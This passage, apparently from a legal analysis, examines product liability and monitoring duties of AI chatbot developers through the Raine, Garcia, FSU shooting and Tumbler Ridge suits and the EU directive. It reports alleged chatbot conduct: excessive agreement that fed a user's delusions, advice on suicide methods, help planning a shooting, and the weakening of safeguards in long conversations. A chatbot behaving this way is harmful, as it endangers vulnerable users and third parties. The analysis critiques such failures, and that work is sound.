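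Lawyers call both tests strict liability, but they are milder than the strict liability in Shavell's model, because a manufacturer pays damages only if its product is defective. Once a chatbot's design is good enough to pass, its developer has no further reason under these tests to improve it.

Failure to warn is a separate claim, in which the claimant must show that the maker knew or should have known of a risk and did not warn of it adequately, and that a warning would have changed what happened. An inexpensive warning can still be useful. A parent who learns that a companion app can foster dependence may keep a child off it, but the same warning is unlikely to help a user who is already dependent.

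### Turning a missing safeguard into an alternative design

The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* shows how a claimant can base a design-defect claim on a safeguard that the developer dropped. According to the complaint, ChatGPT was originally programmed to refuse outright when users asked about self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to give such users a space "to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". The complaint also alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

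The old rule helps the Raines because OpenAI can hardly call it infeasible after using it. Suppose their expert proposes a version that responds to a user's stated intention to die by ending the conversation, showing a crisis line and offering to connect the user to a person. The expert would explain that this needs only a classifier, a fixed message and a staffed service, and that the chatbot cannot go on to discuss suicide methods once the conversation ends. Under *Barker*, if the jury agreed that the existing design had caused Adam's death, OpenAI would have to show that keeping the conversation open did more good than harm.

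OpenAI could reasonably argue that a person in crisis may feel abandoned when the chatbot stops, and may turn to a less careful one. The classifier would also cut off novelists and nurses with legitimate questions. Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations in August 2025, but told them not to use it when a user might be at imminent risk of self-harm. A narrower alternative could therefore be stronger in court, one in which the chatbot keeps talking, refuses any help with methods, and brings in a human.

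Edelson PC calls OpenAI's instructions an "unresolvable contradiction" because they required the model to stay in the conversation without encouraging self-harm. This is an overstatement, since crisis-line volunteers regularly do both. A better criticism is that OpenAI gave the model this task without the training, supervision and, in some cases, ability to send emergency help that volunteers have.

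The complaint also says that after the February change Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, the month he died. This is weak evidence that the change caused the increase, because a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more under any rule.

American courts usually bar plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove a defect, but California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of this rule does not cover strict liability. A plaintiff in state court could therefore show the jury the safeguards OpenAI added after Adam's death as evidence of what was feasible, while a federal court would normally exclude them. The *Ault* judges doubted that a mass manufacturer would leave a dangerous product unchanged, and risk more claims, just to keep one repair out of evidence. Their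 reasoning seems right for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

### The mushroom guide and the flight chart

For most of the past century, a reader injured by bad information could not sue its publisher for a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate wild mushrooms they had picked, and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court for the western states accepted that a book is a physical product but did not treat the ideas in it as one, so strict liability did not apply. It also found that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The judges feared that authors and publishers would otherwise hold back useful ideas.

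Aeronautical charts were the exception. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the same court had upheld liability for a chart used in a fatal approach to Las Vegas. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side in two drawings that appeared to be on the same scale, although one covered 15 miles and the other three. The *Winter* judges distinguished such charts as highly technical tools, more like a compass than a book about using one. They added that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product.

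A chatbot can resemble either the book in *Winter* or the chart. When it tells a user that a mushroom is edible, it gives the user the same kind of content that the readers in *Winter* received. When it continues a conversation with a suicidal teenager because of an instruction from its developer, the complaint concerns how the software behaves, which is closer to the chart. Unlike a book, though, a chatbot writes its answer for one person, and nobody outside the developer chose the words. Because there is no author, the concern that liability would silence authors is weaker, although a developer facing strict liability could still make its chatbot refuse useful medical questions.

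Two suits against OpenAI test the distinction between information and product design. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. If courts treat the advice as information, the claimants will have to identify a separate design flaw, such as the lack of a rule against personal dosing schedules.

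Under the economic loss rule, product liability usually covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself, but not purely financial losses, even when the product is defective. People have to seek compensation for those losses through contract, misrepresentation or similar claims. A ruling that chatbots are products would therefore not help the customer who was misled about a sofa return.

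### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In April 2023, fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented or imitated characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months and fell in love with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the character about coming home to it, and killed himself.

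On 21 May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), let most of Megan Garcia's claims over her son's death proceed. At that stage, Judge Anne Conway had to take Garcia's allegations as true. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than "ideas or expressions within the app".

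She drew that line from earlier cases about games and apps. Courts had rejected product claims over *Mortal Kombat* and *Dungeons & Dragons* because the alleged harm came from the games' ideas, as The Dispatch explains. A Florida court had accepted a claim against Lyft because it concerned an app that had allegedly distracted a driver before a crash, not ideas expressed in the app.

Garcia complained about both design and content. The design choices Conway listed included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, the human mannerisms programmed into characters, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. The characters' sexual messages and remarks about suicide were content. But Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

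That sentence could allow product liability claims over almost any content, since a stricter filter could have stopped most harmful replies. It also means that a safeguard that scans and blocks text can count as part of the design. A developer preparing for such claims has a clear list of features to add, starting with the age check, but less guidance on how its model should respond to a troubled fourteen-year-old who has given his real age.

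Conway also let the failure-to-warn claim proceed, because Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known its dangers. The company objected that Garcia had not claimed to habitually read software warnings. Conway replied that a complaint need not say so, but a claimant's failure to read a warning, or existing knowledge of the risk, can defeat the claim later. On negligence, she found that the company had a duty because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She rejected the theory that the company had custody or control over Sewell as a hospital does over a patient. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

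Google remained a defendant on two theories. Garcia alleged that it had supplied a component of the product by contributing technology to the underlying model, and that it had knowingly assisted Character Technologies. The court distinguished Google's cloud services from the services Twitter offers to everyone, because Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to the start-up's needs. A developer that sells every deployer the same model may be less exposed to liability than one that helps build the product.

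Conway cited Google employees' research into the dangers of its models as evidence of Google's knowledge. The law professor Eric Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway could not consider at this stage what Google had done to correct those problems. Research into risks can therefore hurt a company early in a case and help it only later, if the company acted on the findings.

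On 7 January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agreement in principle covered several families' suits. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

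### What courts have decided about speech and Section 230

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because its users had a right to receive the characters' speech. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media, but she thought they had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it leaves its moderation decisions to an AI.

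On its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the free-speech group FIRE calls the court's First Amendment analysis "cursory". The criticism has some force, because people read a chatbot's output as language and often want it for its ideas, and listeners have a right to receive speech. But the ruling left the company free to raise the point again with better arguments.

A later ruling that chatbot output is speech would not end every case. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a nineteen-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne. The court noted that a recording does not interact with a particular listener or urge that listener on in real time. A chatbot does interact, so a claimant could use the same reasoning against its developer. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let families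 sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the motion that it meant to help murderers, which no chatbot developer will concede.

Section 230 protects an online service from liability only for information that someone else provided. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information as its provider, which seems to include a developer whose model wrote the reply. A defendant could argue that the reply derives from other people's text and the user's prompt. Character.AI could add that users create many of its characters, though Garcia alleged that those characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data.

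Section 230 matters for safeguards because it can end a case before discovery, when the developer has spent little and disclosed nothing. If courts applied it to chatbots, families would rarely get to ask which safeguards the company had considered. Claimants therefore describe their suits as complaints about design. The law firm Quinn Emanuel sees "a shift in how claims are framed" but no wholesale retreat from Section 230.

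| Case | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters* (Georgia, 2025) | Not among the grounds | The judge applied the usual protection for statements about public figures |
| *Garcia* (federal court in Florida, 2025) | Not decided | The judge declined to hold that output is speech at that stage |
| *Starbuck* (Delaware, July 2026) | Google did not rely on it | The judge let allegations of actual malice proceed |
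| *Lyons* (federal court in California, April 2026) | Not decided | Not decided |

Summaries of *Garcia* often overstate the order. Mealey's' *Judge* (2025), a legal news item, reported that the outputs "are not protected speech" and that Google's involvement "imputes liability to it". Judge Conway had only declined to decide the first point and found the second adequately alleged. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* says she rejected immunity under Section 230, but she did not rule on it. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* errs in the other direction by saying that whether the chatbot was a product remained open. Conway did answer that question, with a limit, though her answer does not bind other courts.

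A widow's suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University also involves the First Amendment argument. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known of the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

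### OpenAI's defences in *Raine*

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had told the chatbot he had reached out to people around him without getting help. OpenAI also said he had violated its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit bypassing safety measures.

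The referrals are evidence of care, but they can also support the family's case. If repeated messages urging Adam to seek help did not work, a jury may ask why the design kept relying on them. The number of referrals means little without knowing how many conversations called for one and what ChatGPT wrote next, since the family alleges that it also gave advice on suicide methods. OpenAI's systems had flagged messages from Adam, which is relevant to what the company knew.

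Misuse is the weaker defence because manufacturers are normally expected under product law to plan for foreseeable misuse. OpenAI had written instructions about teenagers writing about suicide, so that use was foreseeable. It was also foreseeable that a user under 18 would ignore a consent rule that the app did not enforce. The defence is stronger if the logs show that Adam deliberately disguised his purpose, since even a carefully designed chatbot can't detect every pretence.

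His earlier illness is the most difficult point for the family because it gives the jury another explanation for his death, and his parents must prove that he would not have died without the alleged defect. The illness doesn't excuse the company if the chatbot made his death more likely, since a product for the general public will inevitably reach people who are already unwell.

### Twelve coordinated cases and a federal one

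On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco County Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', before one Californian judge (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026, JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and the bank representing Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her, opposed it. Coordination saves a defendant from arguing the same point in several courts, but it can slow down families whose cases are further along. Murphy paused all the cases, including challenges to the complaints, until a coordinating judge was assigned, and did not consider whether ChatGPT was defective.

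Lawyers originally asked to coordinate eight of the twelve ChatGPT product liability cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes their breakdown, in which five cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 and two involve minors. Even a perfect age check or teen mode would therefore not help most of these claimants. In the petition, the lawyers attribute the harm to a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, excessive agreement with users, pressure to continue conversations, and constant availability.

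Some of those features have obvious alternative designs. OpenAI could turn memory off by default or limit the length of a session. It is harder to say how much less agreeable ChatGPT should have been, and an expert would have to show that a less agreeable version would have changed the outcome for a particular person. Constant availability is one of the main benefits of a chatbot, including for people who cannot sleep and have nobody to call.

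It is uncertain whether California judges will treat ChatGPT as a product. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected strict product liability claims against social media platforms but allowed a negligence claim. A federal judge in California was more receptive to product claims about particular features, and Conway cited that ruling in *Garcia*. The Raines have pleaded both strict liability and negligence, so they could still go to trial on negligence if they lost the product argument. The evidence would then focus more on what OpenAI's employees knew and did than on ChatGPT alone.

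Juries have already accepted the negligence theory against social media companies. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* discusses two verdicts against Meta from March 2026. In one, the jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The article predicts that claimants will use the same strategy against OpenAI in Nippon Life Insurance's suit over the unauthorised practice of law. The verdicts show that jurors will blame the design of an online service for harm to its users. They help an insurer less, because it would still have to explain why it should recover a financial loss.

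Soelberg's own estate is suing OpenAI in federal court. Its administrator, Emily Lyons, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusions that his family was spying on him and persuaded him that his mother wanted to kill him. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit because it overlapped substantially with the state case over his mother's death. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). His five-page order addressed whether the two cases could run at the same time and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

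Seeborg reasoned that a design that encourages delusions and violence towards others does not necessarily have the same defect as one that encourages self-harm. The company may also have known about one risk but not the other, which would affect the duty to warn. If later courts agree, a suicide protocol will do little to defend the company in a case about a killing. A system that checks only for statements such as "I want to die" could miss a user who is frightened and angry and believes that his mother is poisoning him.

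OpenAI cannot use the misuse defence against Suzanne Adams's estate, because she never used ChatGPT. Many states also let injured bystanders sue over defective products. The main obstacle for her estate is that her son chose to attack her, even if he was deluded at the time.

In October 2026 the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a fifteen-year-old. Headlines about such cases can mislead, because a case may end for reasons unrelated to the product. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a New York lawyer's suit over a disciplinary referral that followed AI-generated errors in her brief, without ruling on whether ChatGPT was safe. *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (Mealey's, 2026) explains that the judge declined to hear the product claims against OpenAI, which arose under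 state law.

### The European directive

European Union Directive 2024/2853 defines software as a product, while American judges are deciding case by case whether it is one. The directive's preamble includes AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or in the cloud. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A chatbot released earlier stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it so substantially that the law treats it as a new product.

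The directive's preamble states that information is not a product, which preserves a version of the distinction in *Winter*. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in *VI v. Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper column had recommended applying grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that inaccurate health advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. Whether a chatbot's dosing advice is information or a software failure is likely to be an early dispute under the new directive. Treating every answer as information would largely undo the decision to cover AI systems.

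Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. Property and data used only for professional purposes do not count. Financial loss on its own and harm to reputation do not qualify either. The explicit inclusion of psychological harm could help users who survive a delusional episode without a physical injury.

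Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Claimants do not have to prove that an alternative design was available. A product is also not defective merely because a better one exists, so releasing a model with an improved crisis protocol does not by itself make the earlier model defective.

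Manufacturers remain responsible for a product after release while it is under their control. They can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose that defence if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If an update makes a chatbot more agreeable, for example, the developer can't rely on how well the chatbot behaved before the update. It also can't use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person.

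The directive's rules on proof may change incentives most. European courts have traditionally given claimants much less access to a company's files than American courts do through discovery. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as long as the disclosure is proportionate and trade secrets are protected. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court presumes the same if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use.

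A court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant must still show that the presumed fact is likely, and the company can rebut the presumption. A family could rely on the presumption instead of explaining how a model with billions of parameters came to encourage their son. It is less clear that the presumption would help them prove what he would have done if the chatbot had answered differently, since that difficulty is not mainly technical.

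EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and must rely on existing national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Awards will also vary by country, because national law sets how much a bereaved parent can recover for grief. European awards are likely to be well below the largest American verdicts, so preventing the same death may justify a smaller safeguard budget in Europe, even if a defect is easier to prove there.

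### Causation and the safeguards worth buying

A family that proves a defect must also show, under the usual civil standard, that the defect more likely than not caused the death. Suppose a company failed to install a crisis handover that would have prevented 40% of deaths among similar users. If nothing else distinguishes the victims, each family can show only a 40% chance that the handover would have saved their relative, so all of them lose. If the handover would have prevented 60% of the deaths, all of them could win, and the company would pay even for the deaths the handover would not have prevented.

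Shavell analysed this all-or-nothing effect in the 1980s. It weakens the firm's reason to buy the crisis system in the earlier budget example, which also prevented 40% of injuries. The firm bought the $500,000 system because each victim had a 30% chance of being paid. If families had to prove that the system would have saved their relative, that chance could fall close to zero, and the firm would not buy it. California's "substantial factor" test does not solve the problem, because judges usually tell juries that conduct was not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened anyway.

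Claimants have some ways around this. They can argue that several missing safeguards together would have prevented the death, since a combined probability above 50% may be easier to prove than one that high for a single safeguard. They can also use the transcript to show that their relative differed from the average user. If the relative wrote that they hoped a parent would notice and intervene, that suggests a call to the parent might have worked. In a few kinds of case, mostly medical, some American courts award damages in proportion to the lost chance of survival. Applied to chatbots, that rule would make the company pay 40% of each family's loss and give it a reason to buy the handover.

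| Rule | Safeguards it rewards | Where causation weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | Blocking failures that would shock an ordinary user, such as help with methods | The user may have found the same information elsewhere |
| Risk-utility | Feasible measures that a competitor or an earlier version already uses | A measure that prevents fewer than half of similar deaths may lose every case |
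| Failure to warn | Specific warnings to parents and users before they rely on the chatbot | The claimant may have ignored the warning or known the risk |
| EU directive | Safety updates, testing of updates, records that the company can disclose | Presumptions help with technical complexity, less with a user's state of mind |

Firms have the strongest incentive to stop chatbots from giving direct help with self-harm, because the transcript shows that help and jurors can see what was wrong with it without an expert. *Garcia* also gives firms a reason to add age checks, since plaintiffs can easily plead the lack of them as a design flaw. However, age checks do not protect the adults in the coordinated cases.

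Reducing a model's tendency to agree with users could help far more people, including those with delusions who never mention suicide. But firms gain the least legal benefit from this safeguard. A family would have to show that a slightly more sceptical chatbot would have changed what happened after months of conversation, and a company that made its chatbot more sceptical would struggle to prove whom it had saved.

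## How monitoring users creates knowledge and legal duties

A transcript shows what a chatbot wrote to someone who later came to harm. If the company was scanning the conversation for signs of danger, its records may also show that it received a warning and when. Claimants can use those records to argue that the company foresaw the harm. Whether a company would be better off in court if it never scanned conversations depends largely on whether the legal test is what it knew or what it should have known.

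### From a flagged message to evidence

A classifier scores each message for categories such as self-harm or violence. When a score passes a threshold, the system flags the message. It may then block the reply, alert a reviewer, or only store the flag with the time and the account. Once a lawsuit looks likely, the company must preserve relevant records, and the claimant's lawyers can demand them in discovery. The lawyers can then put the flags in date order and ask what the company did after each one.

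The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in Adam Raine's conversations for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, when he died. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. The family says that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation with him, although ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text.

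No court has tested these allegations, and the passage reporting the scores does not explain how the lawyers obtained them. OpenAI lets outside developers use its moderation classifier, so the lawyers could have run Adam's messages through it after his death. In that case, the scores would show what OpenAI could detect, but the family would still need internal logs to prove what the company stored and whether anyone looked at it.

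Some of the numbers are better evidence than others. The complaint counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT against 213 by Adam, but a reply urging him to call a suicide hotline would add to ChatGPT's total. His last photograph, of a noose, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm. The family can cite that score as proof of a bad classifier, while OpenAI can argue that the photograph gave it no warning. The rise in weekly flags is harder for OpenAI to dismiss because it doesn't depend on any single score. A reviewer could also have read the 23 highest-scoring messages in minutes.

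The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work. A score that moderation software produced and no employee read doesn't fit that rule well, and is better evidence of what the company should have known than of what it knew. But the complaint in *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, which a man who survived a suicide attempt brought in July 2026, lists OpenAI's moderation systems among the sources of the company's "actual knowledge" of the danger. If courts accepted that argument, they would treat a company as knowing about a dangerous conversation as soon as its software scored it, even if it employed nobody to read the scores.

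### *Tarasoff* and the duty to protect strangers

American law generally does not require people to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a woman the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained Poddar, then released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

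California's Supreme Court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient can create a duty to take reasonable care to protect the patient's intended victim. The duty covered dangers the therapist recognised and those a competent therapist would have recognised, so carelessly overlooking a danger did not remove the duty. The legislature narrowed the rule in 1985. A therapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can discharge the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn the victim and the police.

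A chatbot company is unlike a therapist in that it has never examined its users and may have hundreds of millions of them, but it may hold a fuller record of a user's thoughts than any therapist's notes. Even if courts extended therapists' duty to warn to chatbot companies, it might not cover many mass shootings. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and then did. The court found no duty to warn, because the threat had not identified a victim.

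Claimants don't need to show a special relationship if the company's own conduct made the attack more likely, because ordinary negligence law then applies. They therefore have a stronger case when they allege that ChatGPT encouraged or helped an attacker than when they allege that OpenAI failed to call the police. A company can guard against the first claim by blocking harmful replies, but to guard against the second it needs staff who read flagged conversations and decide whom to tell.

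### The Florida State University suits

Both claims appear in the private suits over the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, in which a student, Phoenix Ikner, killed two people and wounded others. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, filed *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) in federal court on 10 May 2026. She alleges that Ikner had hundreds of chats with ChatGPT, which discussed earlier school shootings with him, identified guns from his photographs and explained how to use them. She also alleges that it told him the student union was busiest between 11:30 and 1:30 on weekdays; the shooting began at 11:57.

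On the day of the attack, Ikner allegedly asked what would happen if there were a shooting at the university, and then what would happen to the shooter. Joshi says that OpenAI's systems did not flag or escalate either question for human review. Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins have sued OpenAI in the same court (*Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* and *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation*). A survivor, Reese Gourley, sued in August, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

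OpenAI denied wrongdoing and said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. In its motion to dismiss one of the suits, the company argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to warn anyone, Law360 reports. Joshi's complaint had already alleged that the conversations taken together "would have led any thinking human" to see an imminent plan to harm others, and that OpenAI knew or should have known that its failures would injure people. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December 2026.

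Joshi's argument benefits from hindsight, since her complaint picks the alarming messages out of hundreds of chats about homework, exercise and dating. Plenty of students ask about guns, or about when a building is busy. The questions on the day of the shooting are much harder to interpret as innocent, but they left little time for a reviewer to reach the police and for the police to reach the campus. Reviewing the previous month's conversations would have left more time but provided weaker evidence of a plan.

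Florida law also makes the failure-to-warn claim difficult. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to impose a *Tarasoff* duty even on a psychiatrist. Joshi may therefore do better with her allegation that ChatGPT helped the gunman.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI can't so easily claim it had no warning in the suits over a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there on 10 February 2026 and then herself. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI had flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated telling the police but decided not to, and she later opened a second account. The provincial government, one of the claimants, alleges that OpenAI's leaders overruled an internal recommendation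 to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

In this case people had read the conversations, which is much stronger evidence of knowledge than a score no one read. This matters especially for the claim that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooter, because aiding and abetting usually requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. But knowing that a user has described gun violence falls short of knowing that she will attack a particular school eight months later.

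OpenAI's main defence is that it had no duty to tell the police. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI denies that it has the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person", wording that closely follows California's narrowed version of *Tarasoff*. The comparison helps OpenAI if the conversations in June 2025 named no victim. The claimants would also have to prove that the police would probably have prevented the attack if they had been told.

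IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) says OpenAI filed the motion weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December. In the motion, OpenAI also defends ChatGPT's replies, saying that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. As with the referrals in *Raine*, either side can use these figures, because they also suggest how many chances the company had to notice her.

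### Taking on a protective task

A company can also acquire a duty by starting to protect people. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the US Supreme Court considered a Coast Guard lighthouse whose light had gone out, allegedly causing a tug to run aground. The Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

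The rule of negligent undertaking, in the version most American courts follow, requires a person who takes on a task that others need for their protection to perform it with reasonable care. A person who performs it carelessly is liable for resulting physical injury if the carelessness increased the danger, if someone relied on the person to do the task, or if the person had taken over a duty that another party owed to the victim.

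Joshi argues that OpenAI undertook to protect the public when it adopted a mission to benefit "all of humanity". The mission is a weak basis for a duty because it describes no particular task that OpenAI performed badly. Lines alleges more specifically that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally took over the safety work before the launch of GPT-4o and cut months of testing to days. One paragraph of that claim refers to "Sam's death", although Lines survived, so his lawyers seem to have adapted it from another case.

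A stalking case from 2026 better illustrates a protective task that allegedly went wrong. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes a woman's suit against OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who allegedly used ChatGPT to produce false clinical reports about her. She says OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. The next day a human reviewer restored the account, although the logs allegedly named people he was targeting. She says OpenAI did not act when she reported the abuse.

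OpenAI suspended the account again on 8 April 2026, which it said was the day it first learned of the situation. The woman sued the next day. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs. This was an emergency order to prevent further harm, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had been careless.

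If her account is accurate, a reviewer had the names of potential victims, which brings the case closer to *Tarasoff* than the school shootings are. A negligent undertaking claim is less certain. OpenAI could argue that restoring the man's account did not increase the danger, because it only put him back where he would have been if OpenAI had never checked. Her claim would be stronger if she had relied on OpenAI to deal with her report and put off seeking other protection.

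The rule could discourage a company from reviewing conversations at all, since a company with no reviewers has not taken on the task. It could also discourage companies from promising more than they do. A company that tells users it will alert someone in an emergency gives them a reason to rely on it, so it would need to employ enough people to keep the promise.

### Later safety improvements as evidence

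After a death, a company's engineers may want to add a safeguard, but its lawyers may worry that a jury will treat the change as an admission of fault. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 is meant to remove that worry. Claimants can't use a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning if the measure would have made the earlier injury less likely. They can use it to contradict a witness or, if the company disputes these points, to prove that the company controlled the product or that the safeguard was feasible. A company can often keep the evidence out by conceding that it could have added the safeguard earlier.

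In California's courts, the *Ault* decision removes this protection from strict liability claims but not from negligence claims. Both rules protect only measures taken after the injury in the case. A mass-market chatbot can harm more people after the first injury, so an improvement made after one injury may come before another. If OpenAI made an improvement between Adam Raine's death in April 2025 and the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026, claimants in the shooting can argue that it is evidence of what OpenAI had learned by then.

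Many federal courts also exclude evidence of a repair, such as a new filter, but admit the investigation behind it, such as the test report that explains why the company needed the filter. The Raines rely on material of this kind. On 26 August 2025, the day they first sued, OpenAI published a blog post conceding that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions". Their complaint also cites OpenAI's published test results for self-harm instructions, on which GPT-4o scored 100% when testers sent single prompts but 73.5% in conversations with several turns.

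A company that follows these incentives would fix the problem quickly and write little about why, which would make the next fix harder. Apologies are also risky, because they aren't safety measures and so Rule 407 doesn't exclude them. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police to the banned account. That statement expresses regret for a decision, which is different from admitting that the law required another one.

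### Does liability reward not looking?

Write H for the harm that users would cause or suffer in a year without monitoring, M for the cost of monitoring, and s for the share of harm it prevents. Let q₀ be the chance that the company pays for a given harm if it doesn't monitor, and q₁ the chance if it does. Monitoring saves the company money if

M + (1 − s)·q₁·H < q₀·H

Even if monitoring were free and prevented 30% of the harm, it would raise the company's expected liability costs if it made the company more than about 1.43 times as likely to have to pay for the remaining harm. Stored flags could easily increase the likelihood by that much if claimants had to prove actual knowledge.

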